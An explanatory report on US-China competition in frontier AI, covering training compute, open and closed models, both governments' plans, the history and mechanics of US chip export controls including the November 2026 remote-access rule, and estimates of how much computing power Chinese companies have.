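# US-China competition in frontier AI: export controls, release timing and who leads

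## What are the United States and China competing over in AI?

The United States and China are competing over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), the chips that train and run them, the customers who pay for them and the technical standards that other countries adopt. Nearly all the companies that build frontier models are in these two countries, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Chinese government has made domestic chips a national priority. American companies have led for years, but in the Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called their lead "narrow and fragile". The size of the lead depends a good deal on what is measured.

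### Making and running a frontier model

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they collect trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from web pages, books and computer code, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch, they adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The network learns things like grammar and chemistry because they help with prediction, without anyone writing them in by hand.

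A pre-trained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. They give the model tasks, let it make many attempts, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. A program can score answers that are checkable, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. Human raters or a second model score qualities such as tone and helpfulness. Much of the recent improvement in long reasoning and software work comes from this stage.

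All of it takes compute, the computing power that goes into training and running models. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of pre-training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that reached customers in 2024, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. One chip would need about 950 years, and ten thousand chips would need five weeks. A company with only a thousand chips would have to wait most of a year or settle for a smaller model. The final training run is also only part of the cost, since laboratories spend heavily on experiments that never become products.

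Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. That is tiny compared with training, but the total becomes large when millions of people use the model and it writes pages of reasoning before each answer. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, because every practice attempt requires running the model. A company short of compute therefore has to choose between serving current customers and training its next model.

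AI chips are processors that do thousands of multiplications at once, because running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. These chips must also fetch the model's parameters from memory quickly, so manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. The H200's memory can deliver about 4.8 terabytes a second. If a model takes up 100 gigabytes and the chip must read all of it to produce each token, a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Operators partly get around this limit by answering many users with each pass. Because memory limits speed in this way, US export rules cover it as well as processors.

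### Open and closed models, and who builds them

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and lets others use the model only through the developer's own services. Officials and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", though developers rarely publish the training data or the full training method.

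A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and posted its weights later that month. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 interview, senior fellow Chris McGuire said that K3 is too large for a laptop or desktop computer and needs AI chips in the cloud, almost all of them from US firms. Moonshot was charging $3 per million tokens, which McGuire noted was more than certain versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. This seems to conflict with technology specialist Alvin Graylin's estimate, in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), that Chinese models sell at a tenth of the US frontier price. McGuire and Graylin may have had different American models in mind, since Anthropic and OpenAI each sell several at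 very different prices.

Developers also have less control over how open-weight models are used. A company can block a customer who misuses a closed model, but with an open-weight model, as McGuire explained, a user can remove the safeguards fairly easily and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Most leading US models are closed and most leading Chinese ones are open-weight, with exceptions on both sides:

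| Developer | Home | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Claude | Closed |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | GPT, used in ChatGPT | Closed, apart from some smaller models |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Gemini | Closed; the smaller Gemma models are open |
| Moonshot | Beijing | Kimi | Open |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | DeepSeek | Open |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen | Many open, some of the strongest closed |
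| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Beijing | GLM | Mostly open |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Doubao and Seed | Mostly closed |

Commercial reasons explain part of the split. Closed models let the American companies charge for subscriptions and usage. Graylin explains the Chinese side's open releases as a way to get developers around the world to test and improve the models.

In the United States, the White House sets AI policy and the Commerce Department carries out much of it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, sometimes with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code security, gained a role in June 2026. In China, the State Council, the central government's executive body, issues the main plans under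 the direction of the Communist Party's leadership. Ministries then turn these plans into programs for particular industries, such as the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The Ministry of Commerce handles China's export controls, and the Cyberspace Administration reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public.

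### What the two governments say they want

In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan aims for the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to lead in using them. The government's online summary groups the plan's measures under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan acknowledges that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

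The US plan aims to get other countries to use American models, computing hardware and standards, while keeping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". These aims conflict whenever a chip sold to a third country might end up being used by a Chinese company. The plan also encourages open-weight models, the kind in which Chinese developers are strongest.

Later orders added more about security. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It also directs the head of the NSA to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted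 partners receive the model. The order explicitly rules out reading this as a mandatory license. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* places it within a broader agenda of keeping US technological dominance over China. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies have been under orders since September 29 to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications.

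China's government set out its ambition to lead in AI in the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. Five years before the US chip controls, the plan listed high-end chips among the things China lacked, along with basic theory and core algorithms.

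China's "AI Plus" policy is mostly about the use of AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy covers fields from science and industry to consumer goods, welfare and public administration, and contains no target for having the world's best model. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats it as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap.

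Chips are central to China's current five-year plan, which its legislature passed in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since the United States and its partners imposed their semiconductor controls. The Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in integrated circuits and a few other technologies. It also promises high-performance AI chips, feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and growth in research spending of more than 7% a year. It mentions general AI, meaning systems with broad human-like ability, in a single clause about "exploring pathways" towards it. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese science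 policymakers still saw themselves as catching up. Many researchers found the new plan more confident.

Both governments want strong models and wide use, but American officials write about dominance and the most powerful systems, while Chinese officials write at much greater length about spreading AI through the economy and not depending on foreign suppliers. Each could meet a good part of its goals without the other failing, which is one reason some people dispute the word "race".

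### Why the lead matters to them

The Action Plan's introduction, as reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), makes the usual case for caring who leads in AI. It says that the side with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". On the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the same sentence has "security" instead of "military".

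The military and intelligence argument is most concrete for hacking. A model that finds software flaws helps spies break into a network and helps the network's owner fix the flaws. Defenders can benefit from getting such a model even a few months before their opponents, provided they use the time to make repairs. Executive Order 14409 relies on this reasoning in giving trusted partners early access and creating a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The Chinese government also has military aims. In 2017, the State Council called for AI to strengthen national defense and for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

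The economic stakes are larger and depend less on having the best model. Some American AI companies have valuations close to a trillion dollars, DW reported in July 2026, and those valuations rest on the expectation that customers will keep paying for frontier models. Graylin doubts they will, because he thinks 98% of customers would not pay ten to twenty times more for a difference of 1 or 2% in knowledge. McGuire worries that if Chinese companies can cheaply copy expensive models by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation, American companies may be unable to justify spending billions on the next ones. Most businesses, though, gain from AI by using it well, and a country can do that with a model that is six months old.

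The argument about influence over standards and values is the vaguest of the three. It is partly technical, because developers who build their products around one country's chips and software find it hard to switch. It is also partly political. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and chatbots there avoid or deflect questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The American plan has one section on making frontier AI protect "free speech and American values" and another on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In its 2025 policy, the State Council describes AI as an "international public good", offers to help poorer countries build up their abilities, and says the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules.

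Open-weight models complicate this argument. They can spread a country's technology widely without being the best in the world, which currently favors China. But anyone who downloads one can retrain it to answer the questions its developer made it avoid, so wide use of Chinese models need not spread Chinese censorship.

### Short chronology

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS announces the first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
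- **November 30, 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **December 2, 2024:** BIS extends the controls to high-bandwidth memory.
- **January 20, 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model that unsettles US markets a week later.
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan*.
- **August 26, 2025:** China's State Council releases the "AI Plus" policy.
- **March 12, 2026:** China's legislature passes the five-year plan for 2026–2030.
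- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security.
- **July 16, 2026:** Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- **September 29, 2026:** Trump orders federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

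## What do the US export controls on AI chips forbid, and how do they work?

US law forbids selling an advanced AI chip to a Chinese company without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wherever the company takes delivery. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers also need a license to send such chips to foreign data centers that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies. BIS can approve almost any of these transactions, so the effect of the controls depends heavily on its licensing policy, which has changed direction several times since the start of 2025.

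### From statute to shipment

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the government to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS often issues chip controls as "interim final rules", which take effect before it collects public comments. That label lets the department bypass much of the normal rulemaking process, as Johnson (2026) explained in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

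An exporter starts by classifying the product. Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, with the most powerful in 3A090.a. High-bandwidth memory falls under 3A090.c. Servers and other computers that contain the chips fall under 4A090.

Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the relevant one is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China (the regulations count Hong Kong as part of China), Russia, Iran, North Korea and more than a dozen others. Macau is outside the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau needs a license even if it wants the chips in Singapore or Frankfurt.

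BIS then reviews the application under a published policy. A presumption of denial means the agency will refuse unless the applicant gives it an unusually good reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale against stated conditions and may approve or refuse it. Moving a chip from one policy to the other can open or close a market worth billions of dollars without changing the list of controlled goods.

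Most of Nvidia's chips reach customers without passing through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them in Taiwan. BIS controls these shipments through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US export law covers a foreign-made good if US technology or software directly produced it, or if it came from a factory whose major equipment is itself a product of US technology. The version for advanced computing covers chips and servers that meet the thresholds in 3A090 and 4A090. Every leading chip factory uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips made outside China, including chips designed by companies with no other American connection.

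### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count that as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS, which gives the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

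Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a manufacturer from changing a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format. The rule also ignores the doubled speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the values are zeros that the chip can skip.

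The number format does affect the TPP of Nvidia's newer B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. The B300 can perform roughly 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 56,000. Its 16-bit speed would give only 36,000 to 40,000, depending on the server around it, but the rules use the highest figure.

### How the limits moved

In October 2022, BIS set its first limits at the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. A chip needed a license for China if it scored 4,800 or more on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. The same rule restricted the sale of equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories that made such chips.

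Nvidia soon made two new chips for China, the A800 and H800. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but communicated with other chips more slowly, so they met only one of the two conditions for restriction. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on H800s.

BIS dropped the communication test in October 2023. It kept a TPP of 4,800 as the main limit and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without that measure, a company could have sold many small chips, each under the limit, to do the work of a few large ones. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a license if their performance density was high enough. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions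 on Advanced Chips* (2023), BIS presented the package as closing loopholes. Updates were expected at least once a year, according to press reports at the time.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which chips of its density needed a license. The H20 is poor for training because it has about a seventh of the H100's processing speed. But BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100 (4 terabytes a second against 3.35), which made it quite good at running models for users.

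BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) controls high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which Huawei and other Chinese designers need for their own chips. Memory already mounted beside a processor is classified with that processor, so the H20 stayed legal. The rule also added controls on two dozen types of chipmaking equipment and new foreign direct product rules for tools made abroad. At the same time, BIS added 140 organizations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, its register of foreign companies to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a license.

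In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to regulate the supply of AI chips worldwide by sorting countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, the D:5 countries and Macau remained under the existing restrictions, and all other countries got quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and double that for governments that made certain commitments to the US government. (That is 15,800 TPP per chip, so BIS evidently had the H100 in mind.) Chip companies and many of the countries with quotas objected. The main requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them.

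A narrower rule from the same weeks survived. BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) after TSMC-made silicon was found inside Huawei's AI chips. Factories must now presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled AI chip, unless a vetted designer ordered it or a vetted packaging company confirms that it is too small to be one.

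The Trump administration repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a license because of its memory and communication speeds. BIS can use such a letter to impose a requirement on one company without publishing a rule. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the company announced that the government had promised it licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The legal basis for that payment was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for license applications. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the revenue.

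BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into the regulations on January 15. Chips already on sale in the United States moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to the notice in the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that production for China will not use up factory capacity they need, and the recipient must have adequate security. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each batch.

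The testing condition also lets the government collect its share without formally taxing an export. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that the government raised tariffs on chips of this class in parallel. A Taiwanese-made H200 bound for China must enter the United States for testing, where it incurs a 25% import duty.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Treatment of sales to China |
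|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | License required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | No license required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | No license required until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| B300 | 56,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that the January rule could narrow the gap between the best chips and those China may get from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. Those figures match the TPP of a B300 divided by that of an H20 and an H200, respectively. The gap will widen again if BIS leaves the limit at 21,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If TPP keeps that pace, the best chip a year and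 a half after the B300 will be about seven times as fast as the H200. The rule narrows the gap only if Chinese buyers receive the chips, which a license policy does not guarantee.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the use of chips they could not buy. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. When a customer in Beijing runs a program on a server in Malaysia, only data crosses a border.

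BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gets around the difficulty by regulating the delivery of the chip. A supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute, directly or through a middleman, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. The restriction depends on the customer's nationality and mainly targets data centers in third countries. Some early reports, including Johnson's, wrongly said that it applied to data centers in the embargoed countries.

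"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Dividing by the TPP of one chip gives the size of the cluster:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 214 B300s

The B300s would fill about three of Nvidia's 72-chip server cabinets. That is small for frontier AI, where clusters have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 760 H100s about 15 months. A Chinese bank or car company can therefore keep renting enough chips for ordinary work, but a developer of frontier models needs its supplier to get a license.

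The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers" so that an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Read literally, the rule would let a company rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centers. Training one large model across them would be slow and would probably make them count as linked, but five separate teams could use them to run experiments or serve customers.

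The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Thai operator imports 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later offers half of them to a Chinese developer, that change of use needs a license, even if the operator has since sold the chips to someone who took no part in the original import. The control also covers chips built into a foreign-made server. US export rules normally ignore American content below a set share of a foreign product's value, usually 25%, but this control has no such minimum.

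Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Losing access to Nvidia could be worse than a fine for an operator that needs new chips every year, but it would matter less to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

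BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exception helps online retailers and social media companies, but it is hard for data centers to apply because the same chips can also train language models. ByteDance, for example, both recommends videos and trains language models. A data center owner relying on the exception has to know what its tenants are running.

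The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted higher than normal. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if they file the required monthly reports. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

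Finally, the rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations for a year and a half without enforcement. It drops the worldwide license requirement, the country quotas and the control on the weights of certain closed models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and gave factories fewer ways to show that a chip is harmless when its designer comes from a country subject to a license requirement.

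The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not clearly cover chips that an operator buys and keeps in the United States. BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", and they could matter to operators who had relied on the 2009 opinion. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

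### What Congress may add

The controls described so far are regulations, which an administration can rewrite in a week. Congress is close to writing part of the policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. Supporters were already trying to attach three chip measures to the bill in July 2026, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections.

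The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. During that period, BIS could not approve the chips it now refuses by policy, but it would still review H200 sales case by case. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools.

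By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The chip measures still needed the consent of one committee chairman, Senator Tim Scott, who gave it on December 3. A senior House Republican released the text of the final bill on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The bill would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

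Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the measures gained support after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November.

### Enforcement

A person who willfully breaks the export regulations faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, without proving intent. It can also deny a company all export privileges or add it to the Entity List. The largest cases have involved established firms. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei hard drives covered by a foreign direct product rule. In 2025 the chip design software company Cadence agreed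 to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

Seagate and Cadence are American companies with a great deal to lose, but a newly registered trading company in Singapore or Malaysia can take delivery of a few hundred servers, resell them and close down before an investigator arrives. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in recent years, and they need the Chinese Commerce Ministry's cooperation to inspect a site in China. The servers are also small for their value, since one with eight chips fits in a crate and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

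BIS therefore depends on companies to police their own customers. The November rule applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under the export regulations includes being aware that the use is highly probable. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense. The rule has already made suppliers more careful. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule that could expose them to lawsuits* that within a day of the rule's announcement, Nvidia was alerting its customers to the legal risk of serving Chinese clients. But a data center usually learns who owns a customer from documents the customer supplies, and a Chinese developer that rents through two or three intermediaries may never appear in them.

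## How much AI computing power can Chinese companies get?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to AI compute equivalent to about 3 million Nvidia H100s. The United States had roughly 14 million H100s' worth on its own soil. About a third of the Chinese total was in data centers abroad, where Chinese companies mostly rented it. The rest was in China and came from domestic chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. The figures for domestic chips and legal imports are fairly reliable, but those for rented and smuggled chips could easily be off by a factor of two.

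These totals are in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, converts each chip by dividing its speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The H20 does 296 trillion, so it counts as 0.15. The H200 is as fast as the H100, so it counts as 1. The unit ignores memory, which matters a lot when chips answer users' questions. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s.

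### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's new processors. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so SMIC prints its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

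Some of the processors on every silicon wafer have defects. The share that work, called the yield, falls quickly as each piece of silicon (a die) gets larger:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so their yield (the share that work) is lower. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for a 665 mm² die. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC, from which Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and for this chip Huawei used two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each. The 950 is easier to make but counts as only 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.77 for the 910C.

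The finished processors then need memory, and this is what limits Huawei's output at present. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in late 2024, before the US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how few chips have Chinese HBM:

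| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

The last column multiplies units by the speeds above; Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips this year, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The total of 1.5 million units matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. The split is less certain, particularly the amount of smuggled memory. The researchers inferred that from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors.

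With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, hardly more than this year and around 1% of Nvidia's output. That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's units, so it will be too low if Huawei keeps making them. The company's published plans through 2029 don't include any more, though. As CXMT expands HBM production, Huawei's weaker processors will matter more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times.

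Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies also design AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates that they and Huawei have sold 904,000 H100e to date, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Alibaba came second to Huawei with 470,000 chips, but they amount to only 70,500 H100e.

### How the Ascends compare with Nvidia's chips

| Chip | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
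|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.4 | 288 | 8.0 |

The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so its score compares 16-bit speeds. The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as either version of the 950 on 4-bit numbers, which many developers now use to run models.

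The two versions of Huawei's 950 chip suit different stages of answering a prompt. Reading the prompt is mostly arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading, where slow memory matters less, and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing.

Huawei also connects more chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 cabinets and has the computing power of about 295 H100s, compared with roughly 170 for a single Nvidia cabinet of 72 B300s. A version with 8,192 Ascend 950s was due in the last quarter of 2026. All the chips in Nvidia's cabinet can exchange data at full speed at the same time, but distant chips in the larger Huawei system have to share links, which can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows real work.

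The Ascends also use about twice as much electricity for the same compute. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

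### Which models have used Chinese chips

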